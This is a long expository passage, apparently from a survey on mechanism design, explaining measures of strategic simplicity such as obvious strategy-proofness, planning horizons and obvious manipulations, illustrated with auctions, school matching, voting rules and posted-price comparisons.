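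An auction illustrates the case of no planning, where k is 0 and the standard is SOSP. Suppose Ann and Bob each value an object at $1, $2, $3 or $4. The auctioneer first asks Ann whether her value is at least $2. If she says no, Bob gets the object. If she says yes, the auctioneer asks Bob whether his value is at least $3. If he says no, Ann buys for $2. If he says yes, the auctioneer asks him whether his value is $4. If he says yes again, he buys for $3. If he says no, the auctioneer asks Ann whether her value is at least $3. She buys for $2 if she says yes, and Bob buys for $3 if she says no.

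Each bidder is asked at most two questions. If Ann's value is $2, she should say yes to the first question and no to the second. She cannot plan the second answer when she gives the first, so she must allow for mistakenly saying yes to the second. Even if she does, she would pay $2 for an object worth $2 to her, which is no worse than dropping out at the start.

The auction would no longer be simple in this sense if a third question affected the outcome. Suppose the auctioneer also asked Ann whether her value was at least $4, and sold her the object only if she said yes. The price would have to be at least $3, because otherwise Ann would lie when her value was $3. But if her value were $2 and she kept saying yes by mistake, she would lose at least $1. So she could not be sure at the first question that saying yes was safe. Each extra move that she can plan postpones this problem by one question,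 so the limit grows with k.

Ann and Bob's auction always gives the object to someone with the highest value. Pycia and Troyan show that no SOSP mechanism can do this with three or more possible values, but they assume strict preferences, meaning that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes that differ for her. Ann's second question is harmless because, at a value of $2, she is indifferent between buying for $2 and going without. Under strict preferences, SOSP mechanisms leave each participant at most one move that affects her own payoff.

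The limit of k + 2 does not extend to allocations with more than two possible outcomes per person. Ferraioli and Ventre give a counterexample that can be pictured as two contractors dividing work. Each has a private cost of $1 to $4 per unit and is paid $4 for one unit, $7 for two and $9 for three. The mechanism asks each contractor up to three questions and is still SOSP. A contractor with a cost of $3 per unit earns a total of $1 on either one or two units and nothing on three, so however she answers later, she does no worse than by turning down all work at the start.

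### Comparing the two models of foresight

Both models give SOSP with no planning and OSP with unlimited planning. In between, they differ because Pycia and Troyan let a participant justify her current move with a plan that she will later abandon. Ferraioli and Ventre describe Pycia and Troyan's participants as optimistic about their own moves beyond the horizon, but this is not quite accurate, because simple dominance also takes the worst case over those moves.

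This freedom to revise plans explains why, under Pycia and Troyan's standard, foresight beyond one move adds nothing in yes-or-no allocations with money. Ferraioli and Ventre's standard still distinguishes many levels of foresight there, and they use it to study how much value a mechanism can secure as k shrinks. They also argue that all levels of Pycia and Troyan's scale are equivalent in every setting, because participants who can revise their plans can rebuild any obviously dominant strategy one step at a time. Pycia and Troyan's theorem on horizons contradicts this, and Ann's three-turn game shows why. When taking later gives her only $2 or $3, no plan that looks one move ahead can justify her first pass, even if she can revise it freely.

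Pycia and Troyan's account seems closer to how an ordinary bidder thinks. She can see that she may leave next time, and that is enough reason to stay now. In the $1 to $5 auction, 1-step OSP implies that staying at $2 is harder for the $4 bidder to justify than staying at $4, although most people would find the decision at $2 easier. The stricter standard makes more sense for participants who may not act sensibly once they pass their planning horizon. Ferraioli and Ventre mention software agents that need new data before they can plan further. A bidder who knows she gets carried away in auctions is in a similar position.

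Planning ahead is also a separate difficulty from contingent reasoning. A second-price auction requires no planning, since each bidder acts once, but it requires much contingent reasoning. Zhang defines action-proofness, which removes only the need to plan. It requires the recommended action to be at least as good as any other in each case, whatever the participant does at her other decision points. The second-price auction is action-proof, but the ascending auction is not, because a bidder who later stays too long would have done better to leave early. SOSP implies both action-proofness and OSP, but a mechanism can have both without being SOSP.

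A task can satisfy even SOSP and still be hard. Zhang points out that a Sudoku puzzle with one solution satisfies SOSP. The solver has no opponents and no later moves to plan, and no other way of filling the grid can do better than the correct one. The difficulty lies in finding that solution among all the possible ways to fill the grid.

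## Other measures: beliefs, neighbouring strategies and the search for the best choice

OSP and the planning horizons apply only where everyone has a dominant strategy, and many useful mechanisms don't have one. Two people haggling over a price, for example, usually have no dominant strategy, but some ways of haggling take much less thought than others.

### Reasoning about what others believe

In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li let participants rely on first-order beliefs about each other, but not on higher-order ones. A first-order belief is about what the others want, for example that a buyer values an object at about $80, while a second-order belief is about what the others believe about you. Each participant is also certain that nobody will play a dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats. A mechanism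 is strategically simple if, for any first-order belief a participant might hold, she has a strategy that is best whichever undominated strategies the others play.

The split-the-difference double auction fails this test. A seller and a buyer submit offers at the same time, and if the seller asks no more than the buyer offers, they trade at the price halfway between. Suppose the object costs the seller $20 to supply, and she is certain the buyer values it at $80. Offering $80 or more is a dominated strategy for him, but many lower offers make sense. His best offer is $50 if he expects her to ask $50, and $70 if he expects her to ask $70.

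| She asks | If he offers $50 | If he offers $70 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | price $50, she gains $30 | price $60, she gains $40 |
| $70 | no trade, $0 | price $70, she gains $50 |

Neither asking price is better in both columns. The seller knows exactly what the object is worth to the buyer, but she still has to guess what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him. Li doubts that inexperienced traders could work out the equilibrium of this auction from first principles.

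Suppose the seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. The buyer has a dominant strategy, which is to accept any price up to his value. The seller has none, but her problem is manageable because she needs to consider only his value, not his beliefs about her. Say the object is worth $20 to her and she thinks he values it at either $40 or $80. A price of $40 earns her a certain $20, while a price of $80 earns her $60 if his value is $80 and nothing otherwise. She should ask $80 if she thinks the chance that he values it at $80 is above one in three.

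Börgers and Li prove that in every strategically simple mechanism for voluntary trade, one side names a price from a list that the designer permits, or declines to trade, and the other side accepts or refuses. One example is a price cap. Under a cap of $50, a seller who suspects that the buyer will pay only $40 can lower her price and make a sale that a posted price of $50 would have prevented. Every sale that would have happened at $50 still happens, because she cannot charge more.

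The extra freedom doesn't always help. In Myerson's trading example, no take-it-or-leave-it arrangement beats the $30 average joint gain of the best posted price. A seller who values the item at $0 would rather ask a high price, which only the $100 buyer accepts, than sell to everyone for $20. If the designer forbids high prices, a seller who values the item at $80 cannot trade at all. If the buyer names the price instead, the same problem arises with the roles reversed.

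### Local dictators

Börgers and Li's general result is that a mechanism is strategically simple exactly when, for any given rankings of the possible outcomes, one participant's choice settles the outcome once every participant has discarded the strategies that are dominated for someone with their ranking. They call this participant a local dictator, because it may be a different person when the rankings are different. The theorem assumes that participants may hold any beliefs about each other and any strength of preference consistent with their rankings, so it does not cover models in which everyone is risk neutral, as much auction theory assumes.

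Li gives an example of a local dictator who is not a dictator in the everyday sense. Each member of a committee ranks all the options while the chair, at the same time, picks two of them, and the one of these two that most members rank higher wins. Ranking honestly is a member's only undominated strategy, so given the members' preferences, the chair's choice of pair decides the result. If she wants a swimming pool, and expects most members to prefer a library to a pool and a pool to a park, she should put the pool against the park. To see this, she needs a view of the members' preferences, but not of what they think about hers.

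Strategic simplicity gives designers of voting rules much more room than strategy-proofness, which requires a vote among three or more options to leave the decision to a single voter. Börgers and Li also found a rule for two voters and three options that treats both voters alike. For example, two friends might be choosing between Paris, Rome and staying at home. Each votes for home or casts a strong or weak vote for a city. They stay at home if either votes for home, and go to a city if both vote for it. If they vote for different cities, a strong vote beats a weak one, two weak votes lead to Paris, and two strong votes keep them at home.

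Most rankings give a friend a dominant vote. The exception is someone who likes Rome best, then Paris, then home. If the other friend casts a weak vote for Paris, a strong vote for Rome gets her to Rome. If the other casts a strong vote for Paris, her strong vote keeps them both at home, while a weak vote would have taken them to Paris, which both prefer to home. She only has to judge how likely each case is, because someone who likes Paris best has a dominant vote.

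The theorem also implies that no strategically simple mechanism can always choose the option with the greatest total value, because once the rankings are fixed, the outcome can respond to the strength of only one person's preferences.

Every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, including the second-price auction, which laboratory bidders find hard. Börgers and Li accept this because they want to identify mechanisms whose logic an organiser can explain simply and persuasively, whether or not participants would discover it unaided. Their standard covers only first-order beliefs, and it is hard to predict from the rules how many further levels a mechanism requires. Suppose three voters take turns to strike out one of four options. The last voter needs no beliefs. The second might learn about the last voter's preferences from what the first struck out, so she needs beliefs about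 what the first believes, and the first needs beliefs about those beliefs.

### Moving to a better neighbour

Zhang returns to mechanisms with dominant strategies but changes how participants look for those strategies. In his second-price auction with whole-dollar bids, a bidder who values the item at $3.50 has a dominant bid of $4. To compare $4 directly with $7, she has to work through three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. Comparing $4 with the neighbouring bids, $3 and $5, is easier.

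| Highest rival bid | She bids $3 | She bids $4 | She bids $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 or less | wins, pays the rival's bid | wins, pays the rival's bid | wins, pays the rival's bid |
| $3 | ties, $0 | wins, gains $0.50 | wins, gains $0.50 |
| $4 | $0 | ties, $0 | wins, loses $0.50 |
| $5 or more | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bids of $3 and $4 give different results only when the highest rival bid is $3, and then $4 is better. Bids of $4 and $5 give different results only when the highest rival bid is $4, and $4 is better then too. In the same way, $6 improves on $7, and $1 improves on $0. A bidder who starts from any bid and keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid ends at $4.

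One strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if repeated moves to an improving neighbour always end at a dominant strategy, whatever the participant's type and starting strategy. The analyst specifies which strategies are neighbours. If all strategies are neighbours, the criterion is the same as strategy-proofness. It becomes more demanding as each strategy has fewer neighbours.

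Two ranked lists are natural neighbours if they differ by a swap of two adjacent entries. In serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance, such a swap can change a participant's result only from one of the two swapped items to the other. A student who prefers school A to B and B to C, but has written C, B, A, can move to B, C, A, then to B, A, C, and then to the honest list, A, B, C. Each step is an improvement as long as the order of the swapped pair could affect the student's result for some behaviour of the others.

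Top trading cycles and deferred acceptance therefore pass Zhang's test, although they generally fail OSP. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the limited effect of a swap in these procedures follows from their being strategy-proof, and whether they are strategy-proof is what a student is trying to find out. In serial dictatorship, she can see from the rules why a swap has such a limited effect.

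### An easy game and a hard puzzle

Zhang uses a pick-a-number game to show how worst-against-best comparisons can go wrong. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10. A player receives $1 for each point of her own number and $20 for each point of the other player's. Raising her own number by one always earns her another dollar, so she should pick 10, and most people would quickly see this.

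Picking 10 is still not obviously dominant, because it may bring only $10 if the other player picks 0, while picking 0 may bring $200 if the other player picks 10. All 11 numbers survive Nagel and Saitto's elimination procedure, so the game gets the highest complexity score possible for its size. Zhang also proves that no strategy-proof sequential version of the game is OSP. If each point of the other player's number were worth only $1, a version in which the players take turns raising their numbers would be OSP. The best choice and the reason for it would be the same, so the classification seems to depend on something other than difficulty.

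Sudoku meets SOSP and gets Nagel and Saitto's lowest score, 1, but it isn't local improvement solvable. Suppose a correct grid pays $1 and any other grid pays nothing. If two cells are wrong, correcting one of them still earns nothing, so the solver has no better neighbouring strategy to move to. Filling in the cells one at a time doesn't help, because a correct entry earns nothing until the whole grid is right. Chess isn't local improvement solvable either, because if a strategy has two losing moves, correcting just one may not improve it.

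Whether an ascending auction passes depends on which strategies count as neighbours. It passes if neighbours are strategies with adjacent exit prices, but fails if they are strategies that differ at a single decision point. For example, a bidder may plan to leave at $1 but to stay at every later price if she is still bidding. Changing only her decision at $1 exposes her to a large loss, and changing a later decision has no effect because she never reaches it.

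Participants also have to think of making the comparison. Zhang predicts better play where the procedure prompts it, as when a rising price makes bidders choose between leaving now and staying one step longer. Several auction experiments bear on whether this prompting or OSP explains the advantage of ascending auctions. The criterion also doesn't predict which mistakes people make. Improving steps lead to $4 from both higher and lower bids, yet bidders in second-price auctions tend to bid too much rather than too little.

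### Finding the best item on a menu

A buyer who faces a long price list has to search for the best option. Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan measured the complexity of such a list by the number of bundles it prices. By this measure, a shop that prices ten items separately has a very complicated list, because its customers can buy 1,023 different bundles. In *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited*, Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2022) propose counting the operations a buyer needs to find her best bundle. Each operation consists of choosing which items to buy when each has its own price and working out what they are worth together, so separate pricing requires only one.

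Babaioff and colleagues apply the measure to menus on which the price depends only on the number of items, such as $50 for any three. A buyer who values each item the same whatever else she buys can find her best three by imagining a price per item. If she would want nine items at $20 each and only one at $40, she can try $30. They prove that a randomised version of this search needs few operations even when the shop has a vast number of items. But with the same menu, the number of operations can grow exponentially with the number of items if the items partly replace each other, as when a second coat is worth less to someone who already has one.

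The measure assumes that the buyer finds the basic operation easy, and it covers a single buyer with no rivals. Babaioff and colleagues expect it to misclassify some mechanisms, as they think any formal definition of simplicity will.

### Lies that are hard to spot

A designer can also drop the requirement that honesty be best in every case and ask only that no profitable lie be easy to notice. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, call a profitable lie an obvious manipulation if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. They prove that these are exactly the profitable lies that a participant who cannot reason case by case would recognise.

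In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder with a value of $40 who bids $40 never gains anything. A bid of $30 might gain her $10, so it improves her best case and is an obvious manipulation. In the Boston mechanism, a school-choice procedure, each school first fills its places with students who ranked it first. A student who is sure of a place at her local school if she ranks it first may lose that place if she honestly ranks a more popular school first. Falsely ranking the local school first improves her worst case, so it is also an obvious manipulation.

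Under hospital-proposing deferred acceptance, which American medical graduates once faced, an applicant can sometimes gain by leaving acceptable hospitals off her list. This manipulation is not obvious, however, because it improves neither her best case nor her worst case. Honest reporting might already get her first choice, and a shorter list might leave her without a job.

Allowing manipulations that are not obvious gives the designer more mechanisms to choose from. Li's *Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2021) notes that some mechanisms without obvious manipulations leave every student at least as well off as student-proposing deferred acceptance does, and some students better off. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) proves that a mechanism that places people as high on their own lists as possible, on average, also has no obvious manipulations.

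Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, studied markets in which each participant starts with a house. They proved that a mechanism has no obvious manipulations if it leaves nobody worse off than with her own house and no two people wanting to swap afterwards. The test for obvious manipulations therefore cannot distinguish among the reasonable mechanisms in such a market. The three authors then extended the test to lies that groups tell together, and top trading cycles is the only mechanism that passes this stronger test and meets the other two conditions.

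The measures count different mental tasks, so a mechanism can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Mental task it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| OSP; Nagel and Saitto's count | Comparing options case by case over what others might do | Planning one's own later moves; searching among many options |
| Planning horizon | Planning one's own later moves | Searching among the options at a single move |
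| Strategic simplicity | Reasoning about what others believe | Case-by-case comparison; the difficulty of the remaining calculation |
| Local improvement solvability | Reaching a dominant strategy through small comparisons | Whether participants think of comparing neighbours; the number of steps |
| Menu-search cost | Finding the best item on a menu | Other participants; the difficulty of each operation |
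| Obvious manipulations | Noticing that a lie could pay | Profitable lies that take more thought, or that people learn from others |

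## Theory: which allocation rules no simple mechanism can carry out

OSP, one-step simplicity and SOSP are yes-or-no standards, so theorists can ask which familiar choice rules have a mechanism that meets each one. For OSP, one test covers every setting with finitely many types. A designer can rewrite any OSP mechanism so that participants take turns answering questions in public, because seeing others' earlier moves only narrows the range of results a participant has to consider. Call a yes-or-no question safe if, whatever the participant's true answer, the worst result of giving it is at least as good as the best result of lying. Golowich and Li prove that a choice rule has an OSP mechanism exactly when, however the designer narrows down each participant's possible types, there is a safe question that narrows them further as long as more than one combination remains. To prove that a rule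 has no OSP mechanism, it is enough to find one such set of remaining types for which every question is unsafe.

### One item, with money

Li proved in 2017 that every OSP mechanism for yes-or-no allocations with money is equivalent to a personal-clock auction. In such an auction, each bidder has her own price, which can only move against her, and she may leave whenever it changes. A seller can therefore let a small firm's price rise more slowly than a large firm's. An ordinary ascending auction is the special case in which everyone has the same price. The US Federal Communications Commission used a personal-clock auction to buy broadcast rights, with each television station facing its own falling offer.

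The price must not reverse. If it could fall from $45 back to $30, a bidder with a value of $40 could not tell at $45 whether to stay or leave. If she stayed, she might win the item at $30 or have to pay $45.

Simple mechanisms cannot carry out some strategy-proof rules, such as the one for the three neighbours' shared project. Requiring one-step simplicity rules out no others, because a bidder in any personal-clock auction can plan to leave the next time her price changes.

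SOSP rules out many more allocation rules. Pycia and Troyan show that, under strict preferences, it leaves only posted prices, which the seller offers to one bidder at a time. The price may depend on earlier refusals, but a bidder who refuses gets no second chance. The seller therefore cannot find out who values the item most. If the first bidder accepts $30, she gets the item even if the next one would have paid $100. Pycia and Troyan suggest that the simplicity of posted prices helps explain why they are so common, and they point to eBay, which began as an auction site and shifted sharply towards posted prices in the 2000s. Sellers may also have had other reasons to switch, such as buyers who did not want to wait for an auction to end.

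### Objects without money

Suppose Ann owns a blue house and Bob a green one. Ann can keep hers or pass. If she passes, Bob can keep his or swap with her. If Ann prefers the green house, passing is obviously dominant, because at worst she keeps the blue one.

Pycia and Troyan call games of this kind millipede games. At each turn, a participant can clinch one of the outcomes on offer, which settles what she gets and ends her part in the game. She may also be able to pass, which keeps her in. To protect participants who pass, the rules must let her clinch anything she was offered earlier if an outcome she has never been offered becomes impossible. Her best strategy is to clinch her favourite outcome that is still possible if it is on offer, and otherwise to pass. When participants may have any strict ranking of their own outcomes, every OSP mechanism without money is equivalent to a millipede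 game.

One-step simplicity requires this protection sooner, by a participant's next turn after passing. At that turn, she must be able to clinch either everything she could have clinched when she passed, or everything that was possible then but that she could not clinch. Pycia and Troyan call such games monotonic. Ann and Bob's trade is monotonic, but the game with 100 objects described earlier is not.

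Under SOSP, participants choose in sequence, each moving at most once and picking from a menu that may leave out objects still available. If only two results are possible for a participant, the designer may let her either secure a particular one of them or pass and leave the decision to others. Serial dictatorship fits this description and is efficient, meaning that no reallocation could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. So even the strictest standard allows an efficient rule when no money is involved, which it generally does not when money is involved.

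Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, prove that random priority is the only mechanism that is efficient, symmetric (it treats people alike) and OSP. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, show that if OSP is weakened to strategy-proofness, random priority is still the only possibility with two or three people, or with exactly four people and four objects. For every other market size with at least two objects, they construct alternatives by adjusting an existing mechanism for a few special combinations of preferences. They offer no practical reason to prefer these alternatives, so losing them by requiring OSP may not matter much.

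Handing out houses at random and then running top trading cycles gives each person exactly the same chance of each house as random priority does. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved this, as did Donald Knuth independently. An organiser who cares only about those chances can therefore let people pick in a random order instead.

### Deferred acceptance

*Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) proves that, for general priorities, no mechanism that always produces a stable match (one that leaves no student and school preferring each other to their assigned matches) is OSP for students. An example with three schools, each with one place, is enough to prove this. From first to last, school X ranks Ann, Bob, Carol; school Y ranks Bob, Carol, Ann; and school Z ranks Carol, Ann, Bob. Each student has one of two possible rankings.

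| Student | One possible ranking | The other possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| Bob | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |
| Carol | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |

Suppose the mechanism questions Ann first, and she truly ranks Y first, X second and Z third. Suppose also that she reports this honestly, Carol likes Y best too, and Bob likes Z best. Y then takes Carol, and Ann ends up at X, her second choice. Now suppose instead that Ann claims to rank Z first, and Bob and Carol both like X best. X takes Bob, Carol moves on to Z and displaces Ann, and Ann moves on to Y, her true first choice. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. The same problem arises if the mechanism questions Bob or Carol first.

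Student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students, so the example rules out every stable rule for these priorities. The same is true of any larger market that contains three students and three schools with this pattern. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that in large markets with randomly drawn priorities and not vastly more students than schools, it is very likely that no stable mechanism gives more than two students an obviously dominant strategy.

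The problem disappears if the schools' priorities are acyclic. Priorities have a cycle if one school ranks a student a above b and b above c, while another school ranks c above a. Without cycles, at each stage either one student is at the top of every school's list, or the same two students hold the top two positions at every school. A single top student picks any school. If there are two, each can claim any school that ranks her first, or pass in the hope of getting one that ranks the other first, as Ann and Bob do with their houses. A district that ranks everyone by the same exam score has acyclic priorities, but one that gives preference to students living near each school may well have cycles.

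Acyclic priorities are sufficient but not necessary for an OSP mechanism to exist. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski give an OSP mechanism for a market with cyclic priorities, where school X ranks Ann, Bob, Carol; school Y ranks Ann, Carol, Bob; and school Z ranks Bob, Ann, Carol. If X adopts Y's order, the schools agree more, but an OSP mechanism no longer exists. They infer that better explanations of deferred acceptance may not prevent mistakes. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out only mechanisms that require no contingent reasoning from students.

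### Top trading cycles

In the classic version, trade between two owners is OSP, but Li showed that trade among three is not. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each own a house, and everyone knows that each likes their own house least. Ann then only has to say whether she prefers Bob's house or Carol's. If she truthfully says Bob's, Bob and Carol may swap and leave her with her own. If she falsely says Carol's, Carol may want to swap with her, and she gets her second choice. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant for Ann, and the same is true for Bob and Carol.

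Many versions of top trading cycles assign ownership by priority lists, so that each object belongs to whoever ranks highest for it among the people still present. Pinaki Mandal and Souvik Roy proved that such a version is OSP exactly when, whatever people's preferences, at most two people own all the remaining objects at every step. Checking every step for every combination of preferences is laborious, but Mandal's *Simple dominance of fixed priority top trading cycles* (2022) gives equivalent conditions that a designer can check from the priority lists alone. These conditions build on one that Peter Troyan published in 2019, which guarantees OSP but is not always necessary for it.

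Mandal finds that under SOSP, if everyone would accept any object, one person must own all the remaining objects whenever there are more than two. If people may prefer getting no object to getting some of them, only serial dictatorships are possible.

Outside top trading cycles, OSP mechanisms can have more than two people trading at once. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) gives an example with four houses. The mechanism first offers Ann three of them. If she declines, she must want the fourth most. The mechanism can then withhold that house from Bob while letting Carol compete for it. If Carol takes it, Ann can choose again from the first three. If Carol takes a different house, Ann gets the fourth. Bade and Gonczarowski call someone in Ann's position a lurker, and they prove that every efficient OSP mechanism for this problem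 is a form of barter with at most two ordinary traders at a time and any number of lurkers. An early draft by Pycia and Troyan overlooked mechanisms with lurkers. Bade and Gonczarowski regard these mechanisms as far from obvious in the everyday sense, so an OSP mechanism is not necessarily easy for people to understand.

The impossibility for three owners also depends on allowing every ranking. Suppose instead that each owner has an ideal house size and likes houses less the further they are from it in either direction. Sophie Bade's "crawler" mechanism of 2019 starts with the owner of the smallest house and asks each owner in turn whether she wants a larger one. The first to say no picks her favourite among her own house and the smaller ones, and the owners she displaces each move up one size. An owner who wants a larger house can safely say yes, because she will either keep her own or get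 one she likes better.

### Voting and sharing

Majority voting with three or more voters has no OSP mechanism. A designer with two options can instead approach voters in turn and let each either impose a designated option or pass, with the last voter choosing freely. If the designated option is the same for every voter, the other option wins only by unanimous consent. Bade and Gonczarowski note that unanimity is the only supermajority rule that is OSP. Each voter moves only once in these sequential mechanisms, so they also satisfy SOSP.

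Pycia and Troyan show that when there are three or more options and no restriction on rankings, an OSP mechanism either lets one person choose from a list or reduces the vote to two options. Strategy-proofness alone is nearly as restrictive in this setting, so requiring OSP excludes few additional rules.

The difference is larger when voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported ideal points is then strategy-proof. Suppose three colleagues use this rule to set the office temperature, and Ann's ideal is 20 degrees. If she reports 20 and the others both report 25, the result is 25. If she reports 25 and the others both report 20, she gets her ideal. Honesty is not obviously dominant for whoever speaks first, because it can lead to a worse result than a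 false report can.

Bade and Gonczarowski show that, for preferences over whole numbers, the only OSP rules that respect a unanimous wish are forms of "dictatorship with safeguards against extremism" and variants that allow a further vote between neighbouring options. For example, Ann may choose any temperature from 19 to 21. If she wants a warmer office, the proposed temperature rises one degree at a time from 21. Ann and Bob can stop it at any point, and Carol can do so from 23 onwards. If Bob's ideal is 23, he can safely let it pass 22, because the final temperature will be 22 or 23 as long as he stops it at 23. He needs to plan only his next move, so the procedure is one-step simple. It is not SOSP, because if he failed to stop it, the temperature might climb far too high. The rule that picks the lowest temperature anyone wants is also a dictatorship with safeguards if there is a known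 minimum.

In 2023 Arribillaga, Massó and Neme proved that all sequential allotment rules have OSP mechanisms. These rules divide a fixed total among people with single-peaked preferences over their own shares. According to *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025), they are the rules that are strategy-proof, efficient and replacement monotonic. A rule is replacement monotonic if, whenever one person's new report raises her share, nobody else's share rises.

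The procedure described earlier for dividing 20 hours of tutoring shows why. An assistant can stop the adjustments when she reaches her ideal, so asking for a change in the direction she wants cannot leave her worse off than she was with her starting share. The first voter under the median rule has no such guarantee, because the office has only one temperature and the other two voters can set it without her.

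### Two different items

Selling two different items in separate second-price auctions is strategy-proof if each bidder values the pair at the sum of her values for the items. Suppose two bidders compete for a bottle of wine and a violin, and each bidder has one of three types.

| Type | Value of the wine | Value of the violin | A lie that might pay | Rival's values in that case | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
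| Wine lover | $30 | $10 | claim $20 and $20 | $10 and $30 | $20 |
| Balanced | $20 | $20 | claim $30 and $10 | $10 and $30 | $10 |
| Music lover | $10 | $30 | claim $20 and $20 | $30 and $10 | $20 |

Any yes-or-no question to a bidder separates one of these types from the other two. If she is that type and answers honestly, she may gain nothing, because her rival may have the same values, and any item she wins would then cost her its full value. If she lies, she might gain $10 or $20, as the table shows. Every first question is therefore unsafe. Bade and Gonczarowski use a similar argument to prove that no rule for two or more items is OSP if it always gives each item to the bidder who values it most and charges losers nothing.

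They also argue that OSP is too strict here. Suppose a bidder enters an ascending auction for the wine and, months later, another for the violin, where the other bidders know nothing about the first auction. If she values the wine at $40, she should stay in at $30. But the test compares the worst result of staying, in which she wins neither item, with the best result of leaving, in which she later gets the violin for nothing. Staying is not obviously dominant only because this comparison pairs bad luck in the violin auction with staying and good luck with leaving. Real bidders seem unlikely to find the wine auction harder because of the violin.

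### The rules that survive each standard

| Setting | Strategy-proof | OSP | One-step simple | SOSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item, with money | Second-price and ascending auctions, among others | Personal-clock auctions | The same | Posted prices, offered in turn |
| Objects without money | Random priority, top trading cycles, others | Millipede games | Monotonic millipede games | Choosing in turn from menus |
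| Stable matching | Student-proposing deferred acceptance | Only for some priorities, including all acyclic ones | Includes all acyclic priorities | Includes identical priorities at every school |
| Vote between two options | Majority rule and others | Voters in turn impose one option or pass | The same | The same |
| Vote with single-peaked preferences | Median rule and others | Dictatorship with safeguards | Includes dictatorship with safeguards | Includes plain dictatorship |
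| Dividing a total, single-peaked preferences | Sequential allotment rules and others | All sequential allotment rules | Includes the tutoring procedure | Excludes the tutoring procedure |
| Two items, additive values | Separate second-price auctions | No efficient rule in which losers pay nothing | None | None |

Each result is about carrying out a rule exactly, and a rule is ruled out even if the standard fails for only one type of one participant. The theorems do not measure how much worse the best available substitute is. For example, with two bidders and strict preferences, SOSP rules out always giving an item to the bidder who values it most, whether their possible values are $39, $40 and $41 or $1, $40 and $100. Giving the item to the first bidder without asking anyone anything would lose at most $2 of value in the first case but up to $99 in the second.

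## Theory: how much value simple mechanisms give up

One item and two bidders are enough to calculate exactly how much a designer loses by having to use a simpler mechanism. Each bidder's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

### One item and two bidders

The ascending auction gives the item to the bidder who values it more, so it produces the higher of the two values, which averages 2/3.

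Now suppose the seller posts a price p, offers the item to one bidder, and turns to the other if the first refuses. She makes a sale unless both values are below p, and the probability of that is p². Whoever buys has a value between p and 1, which averages (1 + p)/2. The average value produced is

> (1 − p²) × (1 + p)/2.

A high price often leaves the item unsold, while at a low price it often goes to a first bidder who values it little. At the best price, 1/3, the item sells with probability 8/9 to a buyer whose value averages 2/3. The expected value is therefore 16/27, or 8/9 of what the auction produces. A posted price is SOSP, so the bidders need neither contingent reasoning nor planning.

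The loss shrinks if the seller can set a different price for each bidder. If the first bidder refuses, the seller should give the item to the second for free, since nobody comes after her and she values it at 1/2 on average. The seller should therefore set the first bidder's price at 1/2, so that she buys only if she values the item at more than that. The expected value is then 5/8, which is 15/16 of the auction's.

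These figures assume that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose the alternative to the posted price is a complicated auction, and that in a share q of cases confusion gives the item to a random bidder, whose value averages 1/2. The auction then produces

> (1 − q) × 2/3 + q × 1/2 = 2/3 − q/6.

The single posted price does better once q exceeds 4/9, and the pair of prices does better once q exceeds 1/4.

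Picking the winner at random loses much more value than a small bidding mistake. If one bidder in a second-price auction always bids 0.1 above her value and the other bids truthfully, the wrong person wins only when the rival's value is higher by less than 0.1. The average loss is about 0.005, less than 1% of the auction's value. She would have to overbid by about 0.46 to lose as much value as the posted price of 1/3 does. If both bidders overbid by the same amount, the item still goes to the right person. The number of mistakes therefore matters less than how often they change the winner and how much value is lost when they do.

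A seller who wants revenue can make the same comparison.

| Mechanism | Average revenue | Share of the optimum for two bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction starting at 0 | 0.333 | 80% |
| One posted price of 0.577 | 0.385 | 92% |
| Price of 0.625 for the first bidder, 0.5 for the second | 0.391 | 94% |
| Ascending auction starting at 0.5 (the optimum) | 0.417 | 100% |
| Ascending auction starting at 0, with a third bidder | 0.5 | 120% |

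The optimal auction here is OSP, so a seller who knows how her bidders' values are distributed gives up revenue only if she uses posted prices.

### Guarantees for a single item

The optimal auction becomes complicated when bidders differ. Myerson showed in 1981 that the seller should convert each bid v into a "virtual value",

> v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that this bidder's value is at most v and f(v) is the density at v. The highest positive virtual value wins. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, point out that this takes detailed knowledge of every distribution and can award the item to a lower bidder over a higher one.

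Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2009 that a much simpler auction, a second-price auction with a separate reserve price for each bidder, earns at least half as much revenue as the optimal auction. Each bidder's reserve is the take-it-or-leave-it price that would earn the most if she were the only bidder. The theorem assumes that values are independent and that each distribution is regular, meaning that each extra percentage point of sale probability adds less revenue than the one before.

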